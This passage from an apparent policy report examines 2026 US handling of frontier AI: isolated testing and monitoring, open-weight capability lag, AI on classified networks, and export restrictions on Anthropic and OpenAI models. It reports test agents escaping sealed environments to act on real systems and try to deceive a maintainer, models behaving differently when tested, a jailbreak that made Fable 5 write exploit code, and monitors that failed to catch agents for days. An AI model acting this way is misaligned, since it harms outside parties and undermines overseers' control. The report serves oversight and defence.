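If safeguards cut the chance of an attack a hundredfold, as they could in OpenAI's later test, isolation has to fail less than 1 percent of the time to do better. Suppose it fails 5 percent of the time and *S* is 10 percent. An isolated model without safeguards then causes an attack in 0.5 percent of cases, a connected model with safeguards in 0.1 percent, and an isolated model with safeguards in 0.005 percent. The last figure is too optimistic if the skill or persistence that lets an agent escape isolation also helps it get past the safeguards. Still, using both is much better than using either alone, so an agency that isolates a model has no good reason to stop monitoring it.

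OpenAI has since begun building tighter barriers, and it now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models in tests where they can use tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

These incidents support isolation and monitoring inside the organisations that handle the most powerful models, including government agencies. Restricting access would not have prevented any of the incidents, because the agents belonged to two developers and a government institute, all of which would be on any list of approved users. Access restrictions can make deliberate misuse harder, and the evidence for that danger comes from AISI's simulations, in which testers told the model to attack.

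### The testers' dilemma

A sealed test protects strangers as long as the seal holds, but it reveals less about what a model would do in the world. AISI's agent could not have tried to deceive a software maintainer in a simulation without people. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and to make the test reflect what a capable human attacker could do. That access taught AISI something important, but it also imposed on people who had never agreed to take part.

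Sealed tests can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would on a network it knew was real, while a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that models may operate differently in testing environments. Giving a model internet access does not resolve this uncertainty, because AISI still can't say exactly when its agent understood that it was acting on real people.

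One compromise is to let agents download from approved sites but not post anything. Another is to fill the simulation with artificial maintainers and customers. AISI is adding live monitoring that can block an action as it happens, along with finer controls on network traffic, and it will require testers to justify internet access. Before July, its security staff relied on general monitoring, which raised the alarm only after agents had been acting outside the test for about three days.

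Clearer instructions would be simpler than confinement. Anthropic had not told its models where they could look for the answer, and it thinks that listing the systems in and out of scope would probably have kept them off the internet. But a test with such a list shows only whether a model obeys stated limits, not whether it would recognise unstated ones, and real users can't mention everything. Testers probably need tests both with and without a list, starting in a sealed environment and opening it only as far as a particular question requires. A clean result from a fully sealed test doesn't show that the model will behave as well when it can deceive real people.

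### How long a restriction can help

Restricting a closed model keeps its capabilities from criminals only until they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. That happens, at the latest, roughly when open-weight models catch up. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index.

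The lag for hacking seems to be a little longer. In July 2026 AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but in simulated network attacks it only matched a model nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3. The gap may have stopped shrinking, but the two organisations use different tests, so the figures can't establish a trend.

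Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, a comparable open-weight model would arrive roughly between early August and early November. A restriction imposed two months after the announcement would then be useful for about two to five months. This estimate could easily be too short, since AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

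It could also be too long. Two companies reached that level in the same month, so restricting one leaves the other's model on sale, though with safeguards. A thief could copy the weights at any time. Once an open-weight model catches up, attacks may also become cheaper and harder to monitor. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with an older Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

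Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open-weight progress had already made the dispute over restricting Anthropic's model irrelevant. He cited a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On his reading, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. That is probably true over a year or two, but calling the debate moot goes too far for the summer of 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it appeared, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Restricting those closed models could therefore still delay malicious users by a few months, which can be worthwhile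 if people use the time.

### What defenders have to do in the meantime

With early access to the strongest closed models, defenders can look for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. But users remain exposed until the software's maker releases a patch and they install it. If finding flaws takes two months, writing patches takes one and installing them at a hospital takes three, the hospital is protected after six months. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after five, attackers have a month to exploit the flaws. WannaCry had a similar opening, infecting British hospitals that had not yet installed an available patch.

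Security fixes can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A large effort to find and repair flaws could therefore produce thousands of hints for criminals with an open-weight model. Software makers need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and organisations need to install updates within days instead of months.

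AISI also recommends the ordinary precautions of controlling who can log in to what, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs. Jackson would add resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, because prevention will sometimes fail. For a hospital this could mean backups that an attacker on its network can't reach, and a plan for treating patients while the computers are down. A government that restricts a model to gain time could use that time to pay for such measures in places that can't afford them.

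Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Delangue is more likely to be right about technology companies, whose engineers can deploy a new defence the same day, and Papadatos about hospitals.

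Who has access during the delay therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. If a restriction also shuts out defenders, as the June directive shut out foreign defenders, they lose most of the benefit of the delay. Unless a rival's closed model is good enough, they have to wait for an open-weight model that can find the same flaws, and attackers can download that model the same day.

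## AI on isolated government networks

American weapons scientists and military planners already use commercial AI models on isolated classified networks. Getting a model onto such a network can take months or years, and some features available to the public don't work there. But isolation accounts for only part of the delay, because agencies are also slow to adopt AI on ordinary networks.

### From the contract to the first user

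An agency first needs a contract with a company that makes a model. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

The agency may also ask the company to change what the model refuses to do. Public chatbots turn down many questions about explosives or hacking that a weapons analyst may need to ask. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Such a request matters more on an isolated network because the supplier can't see how people use the model there, and the refusals it has trained into the model are most of the control it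 has left. An agency that removes them has to rely on isolation and its own supervision.

The agency then needs a data centre that the government has approved for secrets to run the model. The AI company may not have one, so another company hosts the model. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Amazon Web Services, which runs cloud data centres (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing for newer agreements. This lets the Pentagon use secure clouds it already has instead of building new ones.

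Security staff still have to assess an AI system on an isolated network, and an official has to authorize it. In May 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, Microsoft put the model on an isolated network that only the US government could reach. As many as 10,000 people with access to Top Secret material could in theory use it, according to the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft’s Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*. The model was running, but it had to go through testing and accreditation before intelligence agencies could use it widely, so analysts had to wait even longer.

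Someone also has to carry the model's weights onto the network or send them through a controlled link. In its statement on the deal, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In May 2025 OpenAI's representatives brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Because the deal covered other o-series models, the laboratory could take the newer o3 without a new agreement.

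Researchers at three nuclear laboratories share the Venado supercomputer, which they use for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. But scientists had used Venado in its first year for open research on subjects such as new materials, disease and power grids, and moving it to the classified network cut off a number of projects that did not need isolation. That loss was a major reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

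### How old the model gets

The agency has to repeat much of this work whenever it wants a newer model. Suppose a supplier releases a better model every *n* months, and each one takes *d* months to reach the isolated network. The model in use there is *d* months old when it arrives and *d* + *n* months old when the next one replaces it, so its average age is

*d* + *n*/2

If a new model comes out every four months and reaches the isolated network one month later, analysts use a model that is three months old on average. With a delay of two years, the upper end the Pentagon's AI chief gave for authorization, the average age is 26 months and the model is six releases behind. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a delay much longer than that can leave a cleared analyst with a weaker model than one anyone can download.

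An agency can avoid much of this delay by running each new model on a platform it has already authorized, though it would still need to test the model.

The Pentagon allowed more suppliers to work on its classified networks in 2026. On 1 May it announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX and Reflection AI, and it later added Oracle, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. The agreements cover networks at "impact levels" 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security grades for classified systems.

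An agreement does not mean that a model is in use. Reflection AI had not released a model when it signed, TechSpot noted. The Pentagon was also losing Claude, one of the few models already available in classified settings, because of its dispute with Anthropic. At the end of August the department was still developing and testing AI for classified networks and combat, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

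### Reading secrets without learning them

A model trained on an agency's secret files could violate the need-to-know rule by revealing them to any user who asked the right question, and the agency couldn't reliably undo the training. John Beieler, the AI lead at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, said that nobody can guarantee that a model has forgotten a particular piece of information (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*).

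Companies that supply AI for secret work therefore rely on retrieval-augmented generation, which keeps the secrets outside the model. German gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library of documents she has clearance to read and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to answer her question. Agencies often set these systems to delete each session when it ends, and nothing the analyst asked or read changes the model's weights. If she asks about Chinese weapons, the software finds no secrets to pass to the model, because her library has no documents about them.

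The search is the weak point, because software that ignores clearances when it looks for passages may give an analyst a summary of a document she is not allowed to see. Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, describes this danger in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*. An agency can prevent it by building a separate library for each group of users, but that duplicates data and separates facts that belong together. Wilcom prefers a single index in which every passage carries its own classification and access rules. With either method, if an official classifies a document too highly, the software won't retrieve it for people who could have used it.

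Network isolation does nothing to prevent this kind of leak, because the secret passes between two people on the same network.

### What isolation protects and what it removes

Viggh and Tsagaratos, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, argue for isolated AI systems in *Securing Intelligence* (2026). They warn that a model on a supplier's cloud can expose sensitive data, and cite Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT. They also warn that such a model may have hidden biases that influence reports and decisions. It is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read.

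The argument for isolation is strongest for data that might otherwise leave the organization. If Samsung's code had gone into a model on an isolated network, it would have stayed inside the company. Isolation also prevents the model's supplier from seeing users' questions, which for an intelligence agency can be as sensitive as the answers. A sudden run of questions about one foreign port, for example, would suggest that the agency expected something to happen there.

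The case for isolation is weaker for the other dangers. An intercepted email can carry hidden instructions onto an isolated network, although the model has no easy way to send anything out. Any bias the model acquired in training remains in its weights, and fewer outsiders can test for it once the model is on the network.

The isolation that provides this protection also prevents the model from searching the web and limits it to tools installed on the network. When the supplier fixes a fault, its cloud customers may get the fix within hours, but someone has to bring it to the isolated network and test it there. The supplier also can't watch the isolated model for misuse or strange behaviour, so the agency needs people who can.

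Wilcom calls the difference between commercial and government clouds a "parity gap". Commercial customers get new services and security features first, so an isolated model may have older defences than a connected one. Some products may not run on isolated networks at all. According to ClearanceJobs, two CIA officials at an industry event advised suppliers to first ask whether their product works on an isolated network, because a product that works on an unclassified network won't necessarily work on an isolated one.

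Isolation reduces a model's usefulness less when the information it needs is already on the network. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to find targets in intelligence data, and most of Claude's classified use was through Maven. According to an official cited by Steckler, staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software raised the figure to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures don't measure accuracy, and Steckler points out that favourable strategic results from the bombing of Iran have been hard to achieve. Still, a model can evidently be very useful to people whose data is on the same isolated network.

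### Why agencies are slow even without isolation

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on agencies' public lists of AI uses, federal job advertisements and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the growth is probably due to clearer instructions about what to report. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or had not reached deployment.

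Isolated networks can't explain much of that 60 percent, since agencies list only what they can make public. The figure is also weaker evidence of delay than it seems. The list grew 69 percent in a year, so at least 41 percent of the uses on the 2025 list were new to it, and new projects usually begin as pilots.

Brookings attributes slow adoption to a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, purchasing and funding problems, and low public trust in AI. Of more than 56,000 government postings for technical jobs since 2016, only about 1,600 mentioned AI. The budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so a model that an agency chose in about April 2026 could be well out of date before the money arrived for the year starting in October 2027. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses of AI in 2025, and small ones only five. Their missions differ, but small agencies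 probably also have fewer people and less money to spare for experiments.

These findings come mostly from work outside classified networks, so the CIA's experience is a useful check because the agency does so much of its work on isolated networks. Israel Soong, its deputy chief AI officer, said at the same industry event that culture and talent were greater barriers than technology. He wanted officers who know their mission and understand AI well enough to apply it, and he thought people would not adopt systems they didn't trust. But he may see little of the delay that security causes, because products that never pass their assessment never reach the agency's officers.

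Some of the reluctance that officials attribute to culture is also reasonable doubt about AI. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend", because it can be insightful but also makes things up. He said analysts have to know with certainty where their information comes from. That requirement gives them good reason not to use a model that can't show its sources.

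Steckler reached similar conclusions about the military by a different method. He drew on his service as an Army officer and interviews with experts in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities, using autonomous drones as his case study. He sorts the barriers into eight overlapping groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Drones face more of these barriers than a chatbot does because they need factories and have to work under fire. Steckler expects software alone to be easier to build and spread, but still to face technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems.

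He also describes how the Army began to develop a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. That change involved no secrets or software and still took 12 years, so the Army would probably be slow to adopt AI even if it kept no secrets.

The main causes of delay differ in how far they depend on classified work:

| Cause of delay | Does it affect unclassified AI too? |
|---|---|
| Security assessment and authorization | Yes, though classified systems may need more approvals |
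| Moving models and updates onto an isolated network | No |
| Sorting secret documents by who may read them | No, though personal data needs similar limits |
| Hiring people who understand AI | Yes, and security clearances make it slower |
| Budgets that agencies plan far in advance | Yes |
| Habit and distrust of the technology | Yes |

Most of these causes would remain even if an agency connected its classified network to the internet. Connecting it could still remove most of the delay, because one long authorization can take more time than everything else combined. The causes also overlap. If an agency has too few engineers to document its security controls, the assessment takes longer, so a delay attributed to security is partly due to a shortage of skills.

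### Rewarding speed at the War Department

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to change officials' incentives with a memo dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He made the department's chief digital and AI office responsible for meeting the 30-day target for fielding new models. He also wanted future contracts to allow "any lawful use", the demand at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

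Several of Hegseth's orders hold officials responsible for delay. An official who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. Each of seven leading projects has a single accountable leader, who had to give a first demonstration within six months and show progress every month. The AI office ranks other AI projects by speed and impact. In a speech, Hegseth called barriers to data sharing, authorization, testing and contracting "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In the threshold model, these measures raise the risk an official will accept, because she is partly blamed for the benefits lost when she refuses.

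The seven-day rule is probably the best designed of these measures. It requires an official to put their name to a refusal, as an authorization to operate already does for an approval, and the official can still refuse for a good reason.

The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can shorten approvals by waiving rules not set by statute, but it can't train engineers or speed up the federal budget. Waiving a rule also doesn't remove the danger the rule addressed. Hegseth did not specify in the memo who would be responsible if a fault caused harm and a waived test would have caught it. The official who requested the waiver could blame the board, and the board could say it was following orders.

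Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. He argues that soldiers will use AI only as far as they trust it, so careless cuts to testing could slow adoption. According to GovCIO Media, the department is also piloting AI agents to do some of the paperwork for authorizations. This could save time without dropping any requirement, but if the agents copy out reassuring answers that nobody checks, the approvals will be less trustworthy.

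### What GenAI.mil shows so far

The best public evidence of results comes from GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is for sensitive but unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that officials had promised to add ChatGPT, Grok and Claude soon. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude.

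Konkel and Kelley (2026) report in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that in mid-June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the GenAI.mil platform in early July. ChatGPT did not arrive until 31 August, along with Grok, nearly nine months after the platform opened. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that months of security testing came first. The NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's shared networks, take part in such tests.

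This shows that the strategy had not made approval quick, even for a well-known product on an unclassified platform. It does not prove that the 30-day target has failed, because a supplier's first model on a platform needs more work than its next one. The speed of later updates will be a fairer test.

Many people have at least tried GenAI.mil. It had more than a million users by April 2026 and almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By the end of August the Pentagon was reporting more than 1.7 million, which is more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel. Growth therefore seems to have slowed over the summer.

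The figure counts unique users, so it doesn't show how often they return. Many were following orders. Hegseth told every member of the department to log in, and the Navy required this kind of work to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. Some users may have come from other approved tools. Ask Sage, which sells access to commercial models for government work, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 agencies, but its founder told German that new government subscriptions had levelled off since January.

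The Pentagon's main example of usefulness comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Nine writers used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to testimony the department gave Congress in May. A much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. If the two documents are comparable, the work went roughly four to six times faster. This is a single case chosen by the department, and Military Times reports no comparison of quality. Nine capable people with a deadline might have beaten the traditional schedule without AI. The Army could test this by assigning several staffs similar orders to write, letting only half of them use the platform, and asking officers who don't know which staffs used it to grade the results.

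GenAI.mil also shows that an agency can protect data without a classified network. OpenAI says that data its model processes there stays in the government's environment and is not used to train its commercial models. That would prevent a leak like Samsung's if the company and the hosts keep to the arrangement. But Navy guidance forbids users to enter personal or health information, so they cannot use the platform for much of the work of a personnel office or military clinic.

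It also cannot search databases of secret documents. Hegseth's strategy calls for GenAI.mil to serve staff at all classification levels, but in April a Pentagon official declined to give German a timetable for this. An intelligence analyst can therefore use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil to draft a travel request, but she needs a different system to analyse secret reports.

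## The American restrictions on model release in 2026

While the Pentagon tried to speed up its own staff's access to frontier models, other officials slowed the models' release to everyone else. Between April and July 2026 the US government opposed one company's plan to add customers, cut foreigners off from two of that company's models, and approved the first users of a rival's model. From August it relied on an unpublished voluntary framework, and then on an accord with six companies.

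### The dispute over who could use Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the government did. The company announced the model in April and offered it only through Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, about 50 organisations had access, including operators of critical infrastructure and the NSA.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met officials at the White House on 17 April while the administration was seeking wider government access to Mythos. Less than two months earlier, President Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

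Anthropic then proposed adding some 70 companies, for a total of about 120. The White House objected for two reasons, according to the Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Officials worried about security, and they feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson disputing this: "Compute is not a constraint." The spokesperson added that the company was still discussing new participants with the government.

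Officials could have addressed concerns about misuse by vetting the 70 companies one by one. Concerns about computing power called for a different remedy, such as a promise from Anthropic to serve the government first.

The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes an objection that had no legal order behind it. Anthropic still had good reason to take it seriously, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court and hoped to work with the rest of the government.

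### The order Trump postponed and the one he signed

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump disliked parts of the order. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." He also said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

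The draft order asked developers to give the government their most advanced models for review before release. Fortune (2026) reports a period of up to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports at least 90. SiliconANGLE also cites a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had opposed the order and OpenAI had supported it.

On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a shorter review as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order cites the need to protect government and private computers from new threats while keeping the American lead. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary framework for developers.

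Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model, and can help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The government's review lasts up to 30 days and comes before those partners receive the model. The order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does, so a covered model could be released publicly much more than a month after officials first get it, even if everyone follows the order.

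The order disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, but this protects developers less than it seems to. The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A company could not enforce the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no legal rights. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models using export controls, which the disclaimer did not cover. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order. The restriction clearly contradicted the policy Trump had announced, but probably not the order's wording.

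The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and any willing AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its staff coordinate the search for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should come first. This could help with the thousands of reports that AI now produces. But the order does not specify whether, after a company reports a flaw, the NSA may exploit it before the software's maker repairs it. The NSA also has a say in which flaws the government keeps secret, so a company might reasonably want an assurance about this before it joins.

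### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The directive required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, reportedly within as little as 90 minutes, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

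Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government was concerned that others could use the same method to prepare attacks. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The quotation does not specify what the government had asked Anthropic to do.

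Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a bypass. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic thought that no developer could currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so requiring all developers to do so would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

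On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. According to DW, his letter lifting the controls specified that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic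 also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, a team to work with its testers, and a significant amount of computing power.

The letter stated that "a license is no longer required" to export either model, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the Atlantic Council reports that the agreement confined Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The Commerce Department had therefore given up its formal control over Mythos 5 but kept considerable practical control, since it could reimpose the licence requirement.

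### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Quartz (2026) reports that the White House's science and technology office and its national cyber director asked for this limit. They wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release.

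OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The company knew it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch. Altman told employees that the arrangement was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model".

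OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits because it thought they were the surest way to reach a broad release within weeks and it wanted to help design a repeatable process for later models. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

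Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic directive implicitly threatened every other developer. Both accounts may be partly right. A source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of a similar order cannot explain why the cooperation started. But that fear may explain why OpenAI agreed to a 20-customer list, which it plainly disliked.

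### A framework only some companies have read

By late July, officials were close to finishing the framework that the June order required. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how a review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether companies could really decline. The administration insisted that participation was voluntary, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), but it had not released the definitions or procedures needed to check this.

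The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have read the rules, while the government mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework, and several senators have written to the administration with questions.

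The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly name its own party's national committee a trusted partner and deny the other party's committee that status. This example is hypothetical, and the Center presents no evidence that it has happened. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it argues that outsiders cannot tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one while the rules are secret.

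### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House and praised self-regulation over government rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Six companies signed a voluntary accord on how they would control their models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business.

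On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on advanced AI and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the other members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies. The group has 120 days, ending on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to review AI's risks and the existing law and to recommend what the government should do.

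Putting an intelligence chief in charge of general AI policy is securitisation in Leicht's looser sense, but Clayton has not argued for tighter confinement. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has rejected a pause in development and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. He compares AI to aviation, saying the government promoted both that industry and its safety. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the group adopted a charter at its first meeting in mid-October and asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and problems of controlling models and holding developers accountable.

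On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA also released technical guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes its ten voluntary practices. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, to route network traffic through a monitored gateway limited to approved sites, and to be able to shut an agent down quickly. The administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, but CAISI helped write this document under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials are evidently willing to publish general advice while keeping the rules for reviewing particular models secret.

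On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Each will also announce by then how it plans to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

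The accord deals with what models do inside the companies that build them and does not limit who may use them. The summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere began inside those companies, so the accord is a better response to those incidents than a ban on foreign users would be. But its effect depends on the companies, which choose and pay their own auditors.

### How well the danger explains each restriction

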